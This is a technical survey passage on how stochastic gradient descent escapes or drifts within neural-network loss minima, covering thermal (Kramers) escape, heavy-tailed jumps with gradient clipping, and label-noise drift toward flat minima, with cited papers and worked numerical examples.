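For a barrier of 0.1, with η/B = 0.01, s = ½ and |H_b| = 2, the exponential factor in the escape time is 3.3 million for a minimum of curvature 1, 22,000 for curvature 2 and 1,800 for curvature 4. With isotropic noise, raising the curvature in the escape direction from 1 to 4 would only halve the escape time. This sensitivity to curvature under SGD noise is the basis for the claim that SGD favors flat minima exponentially.

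Xie and colleagues timed escapes in small fully connected networks, with 100 runs per setting. The logarithm of the escape rate varied linearly with the batch size, with one over the learning rate and with one over the sharpness, as the formula requires. However, the sharpness test adds little because it repeats the learning-rate test. Xie and colleagues made a minimum k times sharper by replacing L(w) with L(√k·w), and descent on this rescaled loss follows the same course as descent on the original loss with k times the learning rate. The test therefore does not compare valleys of different shapes.

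The assumption about the noise cannot be exactly right either. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that noise variance and curvature have different units, since multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the curvature by 10 but the noise variance by 100. In their theory, the noise depends on the average of the squared curvatures of individual examples, while the Hessian is the average of the curvatures themselves.

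Zhang, Yang and Tu found that, within single fully connected layers, the noise variance grows as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and about 1.4 for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. At 1.4, doubling the curvature multiplies the noise variance by 2.6, which would strengthen the bias against sharp minima. The exponent appears to be higher for cross-entropy because the examples with the highest curvature also line up best with the steep directions of the overall loss. When they gave every example the same leading curvature, the exponent for cross-entropy fell towards 1. The exponent varies from layer to layer, so no single power law describes a whole network.

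### When the noise shrinks with the loss

For squared error, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive a noise covariance with the right units:

covariance ≈ (2L(w)/B) · H

Smaller errors make the slopes on single examples smaller, so there is less noise. At a fixed loss, the noise is proportional to the curvature. This is consistent with Zhang, Yang and Tu's later measurements for squared error, in which the noise varied as the curvature to a power of about 1. The covariance that Xie and colleagues assume is the special case L = ½.

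The temperature along a direction of curvature h is now ηhL(w)/B, so it rises as the weights climb. Each small rise dL costs dL divided by the local temperature. Adding up dL/L over the climb gives a logarithm, so the cost depends on the ratio of the loss at the pass to the loss at the minimum. The full escape rate is

κ ≈ √(h|h_s|)/(2π) · (L_pass/L_min)^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

where h_s is the negative curvature at the pass and n is the number of directions with substantial curvature.

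Two barriers of the same height, 0.1, can give very different factors when B/(ηh) = 10 and n = 2. Climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the loss, so the factor is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Climbing from 0.01 to 0.11 multiplies the loss by 11, so the factor is about 26 billion. SGD never escapes a minimum with zero loss, because every example has zero slope there and so there is no noise.

This partly makes up for the missing accept-or-reject step of basin-hopping, because SGD escapes less easily from good minima. The formula also penalizes minima with many steep directions. With B/(ηh) = 10, a minimum with more than 22 steep directions is unstable.

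Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network with ten hidden nodes that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained it until the loss leveled off near 0.035, changed the learning rate and batch size, and measured how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds. The times followed the predicted power law. They chose n = 9 because it fit best, though it is close to the value of about 10 suggested by the measured curvatures. Exceeding a loss threshold is easier to detect than crossing a pass, and the experiment did not show that the network ended up in another basin.

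### The time to reach the global minimum

Leaving one valley may only lead to another bad one. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, therefore study the average number of steps until SGD first comes close to the global minimum. They prove that, for a small enough learning rate,

exp((E − ε)/η) ≤ average number of steps ≤ exp((E + ε)/η)

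for any chosen margin ε. The number E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract nearby points strongly enough.

E reflects the worst trap training might fall into, even if an easier route exists. Suppose training starts in a valley with loss 0.3, where a pass at 0.5 leads to the global minimum and another at 0.6 leads to a trap with loss 0.1. At T = 0.05, and ignoring the factors in front of the exponentials, the direct crossing to the global minimum takes e⁴ ≈ 55 units of time. About one run in eight falls into the trap first and then takes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 units to get out. The average over all runs is about e⁸ ≈ 3,000. The exponent 8 is the height from the trap to the pass that leads to the global minimum, 0.5 − 0.1, divided by T.

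Azizian and colleagues checked this on a function of two variables with three minima, with 500 runs per learning rate. The logarithm of the average time rose with 1/η at close to the predicted slope. The times formed two groups, which roughly matched the runs that went straight to the goal and those that visited the trap. An engineer who trains one network would care more about the typical run, which can be much faster than the average.

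Their main theorem assumes that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and that there is some noise in every direction at every point. The second assumption conflicts with the account by Mori and colleagues, in which the noise vanishes at zero loss.

The exponential factor is much smaller when the local minima are shallow. Azizian and colleagues bound E in terms of the depth of the minima that SGD must pass through on the way. If the noise has constant strength, the factor is at most about exp(depth/T). At T = 0.02, this bound is about 1.6 for minima 0.01 deep and about 150 for minima 0.1 deep. If every local minimum is global, E is zero and the time grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η.

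Training can be slow even without bad local minima. Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, which are nonlinear models that combine their inputs in a branching structure. They prove that these models have no bad local minima among solutions whose weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. But these models can represent parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd, and gradient descent cannot learn these functions in a reasonable number of steps. The likely obstacle is a saddle that gets flatter as the number of inputs grows.

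### Are exponential times too long for real training?

The main objection to the thermal view is that training runs are too short for it. If we ignore the prefactor in the escape time, we can expect a run to cross barriers up to about T ln t, where t is the number of steps times η. A million steps at η = 0.1 give t = 100,000, which is enough for a barrier of 11.5T. Making the run ten times longer adds only 2.3T. With a batch size of 256 and σ² = 1, T is about 0.0002, so the highest barrier we can expect the million-step run to cross is about 0.002.

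Xie and colleagues accept that large-batch training cannot search for flat minima in a realistic time. Kramers' law also assumes that the weights have settled in a valley before they leave it, which is doubtful while the loss is still falling quickly.

Defenders of the view can answer that real barriers are low. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues found that the barriers on curved paths between trained image classifiers shrank as the networks became wider and especially deeper. The training loss fell below the average peak loss along these paths only after 52% of training in one network and 78% in another. Until then, the weights did not need noise to lift them over a barrier of average height.

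But if barriers are low, training also has less need for heat-like noise to cross them. Entropic forces may still keep the weights in place, as in the experiments of Di Carlo and colleagues. If noise scales with curvature, there is almost no noise along a flat path, and Xie and colleagues conclude that random motion along such paths is negligible.

The alignment of noise with curvature helps more in sharp valleys. Suppose a network has a million weights but only ten steep directions, and nearly all the noise falls in those ten. The temperature in each of those directions is then about 100,000 times higher than if the same total variance were spread evenly. A barrier that looks impassable at the average temperature may be easy to cross in a steep direction. Alignment shortens the wait, but the wait still grows exponentially with batch size.

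A large learning rate early in training is the most convincing answer. It raises the temperature and also has an effect that the continuous-time formulas miss. In *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021) show that large steps make the weights fluctuate more widely than they would under Langevin dynamics. In their version of the escape formula, the term s/H_a is multiplied by 1 − ηH_a/2. In the example with curvature 2 at both the minimum and the pass, setting η = 0.5 and B = 50 keeps η/B at 0.01 but lowers the exponential factor from 22,000 to 1,800. Their simulations matched the formula only after they multiplied it by a fitted constant, but the simulations did confirm that the continuous-time theory underestimates escape.

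When the learning rate times the curvature at the minimum, ηH_a, exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weights leave it even without noise. Noise may therefore play no part in some early escapes from sharp minima.

The thermal view is most plausible early in training, because the barriers are then only a few times T. The same law implies that this ends quickly as the learning rate falls. If the rate drops by a factor of 100, a barrier that was 5 times T becomes 500 times T, and Gaussian noise will not cross it in any practical amount of time.

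## The case that rare large jumps do the escaping

The exponential waits in Kramers' law depend on the noise being Gaussian. Şimşekli and colleagues proposed replacing that assumption with one that allows rare but very large jumps.

Part of the case for rare large jumps is that, under Gaussian noise, the number of steps the weights take to settle into their long-run distribution often grows exponentially with the number of weights, and no real training run lasts that long.

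### Noise with a heavy tail

The usual argument that the noise is Gaussian relies on the central limit theorem. The slope on a batch is an average of many independent random terms, and such an average is approximately Gaussian if the terms have finite variance. But the variance is infinite if the chance of a value beyond x falls only as x^(−α), with α below 2. A generalized version of the theorem then applies, and the sum of the terms approaches an α-stable distribution.

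The symmetric members of this family satisfy

E[exp(iωX)] = exp(−|σω|^α)

for every number ω, where E is the average over X, σ sets the spread and α is the tail index. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. For most other values the density has no simple formula, but its tail is a power law.

The distribution is called "stable" because a sum of independent copies of X has the same shape as X. Adding n copies raises the right-hand side to the power n, which is the same as replacing σ with n^(1/α)σ, so the sum is n^(1/α) times as wide. A larger batch therefore reduces this noise less than it reduces Gaussian noise. Averaging 1,000 examples divides the spread of Gaussian noise by about 32, but at α = 1.5 it divides the spread by only 10. The variance also stays infinite at every batch size, so even in a single parabolic valley the average excess loss is infinite, although the loss at a typical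 step is finite.

Heavy tails also change how a large displacement happens. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, two pushes beyond 5 are about ten billion times more likely than one push beyond 10. If the probability of a push beyond x is instead x^(−1.5), the single push is about four times more likely than the pair. For one push beyond 100 and two beyond 50, the single push is 125 times more likely.

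Lévy motion is the continuous-time process built from such noise. Over a time t it moves by an α-stable amount with spread proportional to t^(1/α), independently of its past. When α is below 2, its path has jumps. If we divide one unit of time into n short intervals, the chance of moving further than some fixed distance within one interval falls as 1/n, so the expected number of such moves stays the same however finely we divide the time. With Gaussian noise, the chance falls so fast that no such moves remain in the limit, and the path is continuous. On a line, jumps let a path get from one valley to the next without passing over the hilltop between them, as a continuous path must.

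For small learning rates η, SGD with α-stable noise resembles gradient descent plus Lévy motion scaled by a noise level ε. Matching the noise in one step gives ε = η^(1−1/α)·σ.

### Exit times that depend on width

Şimşekli and colleagues took their main result from the mathematician Ilya Pavlyukevich. As the scale ε of α-stable noise shrinks toward zero, the time to leave a valley grows as ε^(−α). For Gaussian noise with variance ε² per unit of time, it grows as exp(2H/ε²), where H is the height of the barrier. The Gaussian result is Kramers' law with T = ε²/2.

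The power law follows from counting jumps. Descent undoes the small pushes, so the weight spends nearly all its time close to the bottom. A jump from there succeeds if it is longer than the distance a to the edge. In the theorem's units, jumps of Lévy motion longer than x arrive at a rate of 2/(αx^α), counting both directions. Since the noise is multiplied by ε, the jump must have a length of at least a/ε before scaling. For a valley whose edges both lie at distance a, the average wait is one over the rate:

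average exit time ≈ (α/2)·(a/ε)^α

Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019), in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, give this formula with its error term. The barrier's height does not appear in the formula.

In a valley with a = 1 and a barrier of 0.1, the average escape time under heavy-tailed noise with α = 1.5 is about 24 units when ε = 0.1 and 67 when ε = 0.05. For Gaussian noise, the same halving of ε raises the exponential factor in the escape time from about 500 million to 5.5 × 10³⁴.

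Suppose there are two valleys, a narrow one with its minimum at −1 and a wide one with its minimum at 3, separated by a hilltop at 0. The loss rises without limit on the outer sides, so the process can escape a valley only by jumping towards the other one. The jump must be longer than 1 from the narrow valley's minimum and longer than 3 from the wide valley's. At α = 1.5, the wait in the wide valley is 3^1.5 ≈ 5.2 times as long, so the process spends 5.2/6.2, or about 84%, of its time there. Deepening the narrow valley would not change this. With Gaussian noise at a temperature of 0.01, deepening it by 0.1 would multiply the wait there by about 22,000.

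Heavier tails speed up escape, but they do not strengthen the preference for wide valleys. Şimşekli and colleagues write that a smaller α, meaning heavier tails, makes a jump into a wide basin more likely. But in their own two-valley formula, the ratio of time spent in the wide valley to time spent in the narrow one is 3^α, so the wide valley's share falls from about 89% at α = 1.9 to 77% at α = 1.1.

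Jumps can also pass over a valley. Suppose the only way out of a valley is to the right, where its edge is at distance 1 from the minimum and the next valley ends at distance 2 from that same minimum. At α = 1.5, a jump longer than 1 has a 2^(−1.5), or 35%, chance of also being longer than 2. About a third of exits therefore land beyond the neighboring valley.

### Clipping and the number of jumps

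Engineers often prevent such jumps with gradient clipping, which shortens any update longer than a threshold b to length b and keeps its direction. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*, showed that clipping makes the escape time depend more strongly on the width of the minimum.

If the nearest edge lies at distance r from the minimum, a clipped run needs at least

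J = ⌈r/b⌉

large jumps to escape, where the brackets mean rounding up. To move the weights by a distance of about 1, the gradient noise must reach about 1/η, which happens with a probability of about η^α per step. One jump therefore takes about η^(−α) steps. If the valley needs two, the second must come before descent has undone the first, within about 1/η steps. The chance of that is about (1/η)·η^α = η^(α−1). Each further jump lengthens the wait by the same factor, so the total is about

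η^(−(1 + J(α − 1))) steps.

The table gives this quantity for α = 1.5. The actual waits also depend on constants set by the noise and the shape of the valley.

| Learning rate η | One jump | Two jumps | Three jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 32,000 | 1 million | 32 million |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |

A run that alternates between a narrow valley, which takes one jump to escape, and a wide valley, which takes two, would spend about 9% of its time in the narrow one at η = 0.01, 3% at 0.001 and 1% at 0.0001. This share goes to zero as the learning rate does. Without clipping, one jump is enough to escape any valley, so as the learning rate falls, all the escape times grow at the same rate and the narrow valley's share stays fixed. Clipping makes the share shrink because it greatly slows escape from valleys wider than b but hardly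 slows escape from narrower ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a curve with four valleys, using a tail index of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.5. The weight could not leave the interval from −1.6 to 1.6.

| Minimum | Distance to the nearest edge | Jumps needed |
|---|---|---|
| −1.51 | 0.21 | 1 |
| −0.66 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 1.32 | 0.62 | 2 |

Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, ran this simulation ten times for each kind of noise. Each run took 10 million steps at η = 0.001 and started in the narrow valley around 0.49. With heavy-tailed noise and no clipping, the runs kept moving among all four valleys. With clipping, they spent almost all their time in the two wide ones. The runs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 never left the starting valley.

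Under the stated noise distribution, a jump long enough to leave the starting valley occurs about once in 12,000 steps. After one such jump, the chance of another in the same direction within 1,000 steps is only about 1 in 20. This explains why the weight stays so much longer in valleys that take two jumps to leave. The typical heavy-tailed push was also about one-ninth the size of the typical Gaussian one, so the escapes came from rare large jumps and not from stronger noise overall.

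Wang and colleagues also timed exits from the valley around −0.66. Leaving takes one jump without clipping, two with a clipping threshold of b = 0.5, and three with b = 0.28, so the wait should grow as 1/η to the power 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, respectively, where η is the learning rate. Averages over 20 exits followed these power laws for learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.0001, or down to 0.001 for the smallest threshold. With that threshold and a learning rate of 0.001, some runs reached the limit of 50 million steps before leaving, so the plotted average is too low.

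### From one dimension to many

Wang and Rhee proved that the same elimination occurs with any number of weights. As the learning rate goes to zero, a clipped run that lasts long enough spends nearly all its time close to the minima that take the most jumps to leave. In more than one dimension, J can be smaller than ⌈r/b⌉. After the first jump, the descent may follow a curved path that passes closer to the edge than the minimum is, and a second jump from there can cross the edge even when two jumps in a straight line from the minimum would not reach it.

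The theorem also requires that runs can move among all the valleys by their easiest exits. Suppose a middle valley has edges 0.6 to the left and 0.9 to the right of its minimum. At b = 0.5, both exits take two jumps. At b = 0.4, the left exit still takes two jumps but the right exit takes three, so runs almost always leave to the left. If the valleys on the left lead only back to the middle, runs rarely reach the valleys on the right. The preference for width then holds only within each group of valleys that runs can move among, and a small threshold b may keep training away from a wider valley elsewhere.

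These results hold for any tail index α above 1, including noise with finite variance, which the ordinary central limit theorem covers. But for α = 3 and η = 0.001, a one-jump exit takes on the order of 10⁹ steps and a two-jump exit 10¹⁵. Wang and Rhee acknowledge that exits can take prohibitively long when the tail is not heavy enough.

*First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2026) removes one of the less realistic assumptions of their earlier work by letting the noise distribution vary with the current weights. It does so in a real network, where the slopes on single examples change during training. The paper derives the joint limiting distribution of the exit time and exit point. In this limit, the exit time is exponentially distributed and independent of the exit point, so a late exit is as likely as an early one to lead to a given neighboring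 valley.

The theory also describes how the exit time changes with the threshold b. In a valley of radius 1, lowering b from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves J at 2, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 raises J from 2 to 3. At α = 1.5 and η = 0.001, that increase in J makes the exit time about 32 times longer. The formula J = ⌈r/b⌉ is exact if, throughout the valley, descent never moves the weights further from the minimum.

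The theorem still requires the tail index to be the same everywhere and large pushes to be possible in all directions at every point. It therefore doesn't cover Mori and colleagues' account of squared error, in which the noise vanishes at zero loss.

### Heavy-tailed weights from light-tailed noise

The explanations so far attribute the large jumps to the gradient noise itself. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) showed in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* that the weights can have a heavy-tailed distribution even when the noise does not.

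Consider a model with one weight w that predicts y from an input x, with loss ½(y − wx)². A step of SGD on one example gives

w ← (1 − ηx²)·w + ηxy

The second term is an additive push, the kind of noise most theories consider. The first multiplies the weight by a factor that depends on the example. When ηx² exceeds 2, the factor is below −1, so the step overshoots and moves the weight further out. A few such examples in a row can move it a long way.

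Call the random factor A. The process settles into a steady distribution if the average of log |A| is negative. Suppose that far from the minimum, the chance of a distance beyond x is C·x^(−α). To end up beyond x after multiplication by A, the weight must start beyond x/|A|, so the chance becomes C·x^(−α) times the average of |A|^α. Light additive noise hardly changes the far tail. The distribution therefore stays the same from step to step only if

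E[|A|^α] = 1

which determines the tail index.

Suppose each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by either 0.5 or 1.32, with equal probability. The average of the squared multiplier is (0.25 + 1.74)/2, almost exactly 1, so the tail index is about 2, the threshold below which the variance is infinite. A single step increases the distance by at most 32%, but ten increases in a row multiply it by 16, which happens on average once in 1,024 sequences of ten steps.

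These factors correspond to batches where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.5 and 2.32, which gives multipliers of 0.5 and −1.32. Their average is −0.41, so full-batch descent would converge quickly. The heavy tail comes from the difference between batches, so a calculation using only the average curvature would miss it.

Small changes to the settings can thin or remove the heavy tail. Combining two of these batches into one gives an intermediate multiplier of −0.41 half the time and raises the tail index from 2 to about 4.9. Halving the learning rate instead gives multipliers of 0.75 and −0.16, which both shrink the distance to the minimum, so the power law disappears. For linear regression, Hodgkinson and Mahoney show that the tail is always heavy if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. It can be light only if the inputs are bounded and the learning rate is small enough.

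Wang and colleagues point out that heavy-tailed weights do not imply heavy-tailed gradient noise, so such weights do not justify applying the theorem about Lévy jumps. When random multiplication produces a long excursion, the weights move in a series of growing steps, and the loss can turn them back at intermediate points. In simulations with strong multiplicative noise, Hodgkinson and Mahoney saw exits that seemed to depend on basin width, but they left the theory of such exits to future work.

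One test compared three kinds of noise on a one-dimensional curve with many valleys, whose lowest and widest minimum is at zero. Gaussian additive noise moved the weight between valleys only when it was strong, and strong noise also scattered the weight within each valley. Heavy-tailed additive noise moved the weight between valleys more easily but also scattered it. Multiplicative noise moved the weight between valleys and still kept it close to their bottoms, because noise proportional to the slope vanishes where the slope is zero. The heavy-tailed noise had a tail index of 3 and therefore finite variance.

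Hodgkinson and Mahoney also trained a small network on one example at a time and plotted its path along three directions. The path had sudden jumps that did not appear when they used full-batch descent with Gaussian noise of similar average covariance. Such a plot shows that the movement was uneven, but it cannot show whether the network entered a different basin.

### How far the premises hold

The theorems describe the limit in which the learning rate η goes to zero. To leave a valley of radius 1 in one step at η = 0.001, the gradient noise has to reach about 1,000, and it has to be larger still as η falls. A finite dataset has finitely many batches, so the noise at any given weights has a maximum, and a one-step exit is impossible below some learning rate. This maximum also means that the noise can follow a power law only over a limited range, and the theory applies only if that range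 includes jumps comparable to the valley's width.

SGD also moves in discrete steps, while Pavlyukevich's theorem concerns continuous time. Şimşekli and colleagues give a condition under which the discrete and continuous versions have similar exit times, for a process that also includes some Gaussian noise. Part of the condition requires the learning rate to shrink as the inverse square of the number of weights, which is a factor of 10⁻¹² for a million weights. The condition may be far stricter than necessary, but it offers no guarantee for a network of realistic size. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by analyzing the discrete steps directly.

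The theory of clipping keeps b, the longest allowed change in the weights, fixed as the learning rate falls. Engineers usually limit the gradient instead, so the longest step is the learning rate times that limit. With a gradient limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, no step can be longer than 0.001, and leaving a valley of radius 1 would take at least 1,000 steps. Large jumps cannot explain the escape under this form of clipping. Wang and colleagues used gradient limits of 5 and 20 at a learning rate of 0.05 in their main network experiments, which allowed steps of up to 0.25 and 1.

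The original model also assumes that the noise on each weight is independent and has the same tail index, so a large jump almost never changes more than one weight. In a network, however, an unusual batch can produce large slopes for many weights at once. The later theorems allow jumps in any direction, but escape can then take much longer when there are many weights. Suppose the only edge of a valley is a flat wall, and jumps are equally likely in all directions. A jump of length R typically moves the weights only about R/√d towards the wall, where d is the number of weights. The wait to escape is therefore longer than with a single weight by a factor of about d^(α/2), which is about 32,000 for a million weights at α = 1.5.

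Clipping makes escape in a single jump much less likely when there are many weights. With 1,000 weights and a wall half the clipping threshold away, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ maximum-length jumps in random directions would cross it. Under the theorem, this is still a one-jump valley because a single jump can cross the wall. Real gradient noise is concentrated in certain directions, which could make the exit much easier or rule it out. The number of jumps needed is therefore not enough to predict the escape time in a large network.

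The proofs also assume that the minima are isolated points. Large networks have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and Şimşekli and colleagues listed non-isolated minima as an important open problem. Wang and colleagues tested a two-dimensional surface with a line of minima at the bottom of one of its two large valleys. Over 30 million steps with clipping, the weights still spent much less time in the two small valleys than they did without clipping, and they moved along the whole line. This suggests that the effect doesn't require isolated minima, at least with two weights.

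All these results also depend on the noise being heavy-tailed. Şimşekli and colleagues reported heavy-tailed noise in their networks, but Wang and colleagues found light-tailed noise in their image-classification tasks and had to add the heavy tails.

Even if the jumps are real, a preference for wide basins is useful only if they give better results on new data. Wang and colleagues concede that a sharp minimum can lie in a wide basin, like the notch in the floor of the earlier example curve. Rescaling the layers can change both the curvature and the distance to the basin's edge without changing the network's output.

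Jumps also carry training out of good narrow minima. In the two-valley example, suppose the narrow valley has a loss of 0 at its minimum and the wide one has a loss of 0.3. With unclipped jumps at α = 1.5, the weight would still spend 84% of its time in the wide valley. Clipping with a threshold between 1 and 3 would raise this share towards 100% as the learning rate fell, so a run that ended by lowering its learning rate would probably finish there, at a loss of 0.3. Gaussian noise at a temperature of 0.05 would eventually favor the narrow valley, because the density of the weights is e⁶ ≈ 400 times as high at its bottom as at the bottom of the wide one. Basin-hopping would keep the better of the two minima it found.

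## The case that noise steers training toward flat regions without crossing barriers

In a third account, unlike escape by heat or by rare jumps, training can improve without leaving a basin. Large networks often have many more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, point out that the perfect fits to n examples typically form a surface of D − n dimensions, where D is the number of weights. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the surface has 950,000 dimensions. Noise can move the weights a long way along this surface without crossing a barrier, and on this account it moves them toward lower curvature.

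This drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, while Li and colleagues expect an escape to another basin to take on the order of exp(1/η) steps. Ignoring constants, at η = 0.01 the drift takes 10,000 steps and the escape about 10⁴³.

### The drift along a valley floor

The simplest case has two weights and the loss

L = ½a(y)x²

The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so the valley has a flat floor along y. The function a(y) is the curvature across the valley, which can vary along the floor.

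The slope in the y direction is ½a′(y)x², where a′ is the derivative of a. It is zero on the floor, but noise keeps x away from zero. The mean of x² is about ησ²/(2Ba), the variance for a single parabolic valley. Substituting this gives the average force on y:

−½a′(y) · ησ²/(2Ba(y)) = −(ησ²/4B) · d ln a(y)/dy

The force points toward smaller curvature. Whichever side of the floor x is on, the loss at a given distance from the floor is lower where the walls are less steep, so the pushes on y do not cancel. Physicists call this an entropic force. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive it from the same model in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*.

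Now let a(y) = exp(y), so that ln a(y) = y and the force is the same everywhere. With η = 0.1, B = 1 and σ² = 1, the force is −0.025. On average, each step moves y by η times the force, or −0.0025, so the curvature halves about every 277 steps. Doubling the batch size halves the drift per step, and halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter.

Without noise, x shrinks to zero and y stops changing. Full-batch descent with small steps from x = 1 and y = 0 ends at y = −0.25.

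The noise floor in this valley is ησ²/(4B) at every curvature, so the drift does not lower the average training loss, and any benefit has to appear on new data.

Random motion can also hide the drift. If the noise is equally strong in both directions, y receives a random push with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step, and the drift overtakes this random walk only after about 1,600 steps. The drift becomes visible much sooner if the noise is concentrated in steep directions, because the noise then causes little random motion along the floor.

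### Random errors in the labels

Ordinary sampling noise may not last long enough for a slow drift, because with squared error it disappears once the network fits every example.

Label-noise SGD prevents this by adding a fresh random error, +δ or −δ, to each label every time it is used. Even a network that fits the true labels perfectly now has an apparent error of δ on each example. The variance of the slopes is therefore δ² times the squared sensitivity of the output to the weights, which at a perfect fit is δ² times the curvature. In the two-weight valley, this means replacing σ² with δ²a(y), and the force becomes

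−(ηδ²/4B) · a′(y)

The drift now reduces a(y) itself instead of its logarithm. Li and colleagues prove more generally that noise of equal strength in all directions tends to lower the logarithm of the product of the nonzero curvatures, and that label noise lowers their sum, the trace of the Hessian.

The founding result is by Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They proved that a perfect fit attracts label-noise SGD only if no nearby perfect fit has a lower value of

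(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i and the gradient is with respect to the weights. For a loss of half the squared error, this equals the trace of the Hessian.

In one experiment, Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix with only five independent columns from 2,500 measurements. Training quickly fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but the error on new measurements stayed large unless label noise was added, in which case it fell to zero over a time proportional to 1/η². They also note that label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, with labels y + δ and y − δ. So if a dataset contains contradictory labels that no network can fit, sampling noise can persist without any added label noise.

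The original theorem covered only small movements around a perfect fit. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to long paths. They showed that label-noise SGD behaves like descent on

L + λR, with λ = ηδ²/B

where R is about a quarter of the trace of the Hessian when the learning rate is small. Starting near a perfect fit, it comes close to a point where this combined loss is stationary, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of 1/η. Large learning rates add a further penalty on the steepest directions. The exact contribution to R from a direction of curvature h is −ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η). This is 3% above h/4 when ηh = 0.1, 39% above it when ηh = 1, and about three times as large when ηh = 1.9.

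Damian and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, starting from two sets of weights that fitted all the training data but did badly on new images. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The second came from a network first trained to memorize random labels, and had 48%. They then continued training from each with 20% of the labels flipped at random. Test accuracy from the first start rose to the level that ordinary SGD reaches from random weights, and from the second it came within 1% of that level. The trace fell as accuracy rose. They used three random seeds. They did not check whether training crossed any barriers, so the recovery is consistent with drift but doesn't rule out an escape over one.

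The results for label noise do not necessarily apply to the noise from ordinary batches. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which ordinary SGD cycles forever, so its drift cannot steadily reduce any fixed measure of sharpness.

### When a flatter solution is a better one

Li and colleagues give a case where lower curvature provably improves results on new data. Their model predicts from d inputs with coefficients wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and only κ of the true coefficients are nonzero. With inputs of ±1, the trace of the Hessian is four times the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ² over all j. For a given coefficient wⱼ, the smallest possible value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |wⱼ|, so the drift minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Minimizing that sum is a standard way to find solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

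As a result, label-noise SGD needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Gradient descent without noise needs a number proportional to d when the starting weights are so large that the model behaves almost linearly. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, the model trained without noise would still have at least 90% of the error of a model that always predicts zero.

Label noise can also help in a way that does not depend on curvature. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied a two-layer network. Each input contained a weak signal, shared by all examples of its class, and strong random noise unique to that example. Full-batch descent memorized the input noise. Its training loss could fall as low as desired, but it still misclassified at least 24% of new examples. When training flipped a small share of the labels at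 random at every step, the error on new examples approached zero as the number of inputs grew, although the training loss stayed high.

The flips limit how confident the network can become on each example. With a tenth of the labels flipped, the average update from an example reverses direction once the output in favor of its true label exceeds ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Huang and colleagues show that memorization then stays limited while the shared signal keeps growing. They also trained an image classifier on pictures with added noise, and label noise helped more as the pictures got noisier. The success of label noise alone is therefore not evidence that flatness caused it.

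### Why connected solutions can stay apart

The force toward flat regions can also stop training from moving between two connected solutions, if the curvature is higher in the middle of the path between them. In Di Carlo and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, this force even moved the weights toward higher loss.

The two-weight valley shows how that can happen. Suppose the floor slopes down by 0.01 for each unit of y, while the walls steepen as exp(y). At η = 0.1, the noise pushes y back with a force of 0.025, which exceeds the slope's pull of 0.01, so the weights climb. Below η = 0.04, they descend. Liu and colleagues call the first case entropic trapping.

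In Di Carlo and colleagues' classifiers, the loss dropped near the start of the path and then stayed almost constant, while the curvature kept rising toward the middle. The rise in curvature was therefore not a side effect of falling loss. The force also appeared stronger with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, and with the Adam optimizer.

To see when this separation arises, they trained copies of a network together for some time, then gave each copy the data in a different order. As they delayed the split, the loss barrier on the straight line between the finished copies quickly disappeared, but a bump in curvature remained even for much later splits. This suggests that loss barriers matter more early in training and entropic ones later, although here they measured only the curvature, not the force. Their method for finding curved paths also searches for low loss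 rather than low curvature, so it may have missed flatter routes.

The entropic force was barely detectable in a language model. Liu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 at constant learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, then ended every run at 0.0006. Without an entropic force, the final loss should depend only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and it nearly did. For the same sum, smaller rates gave a slightly lower loss, as they would if the valley narrowed a little along the way. The runs covered only early training, and the force may grow as the valleys become steeper.

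### Sharp and flat versions of the same network

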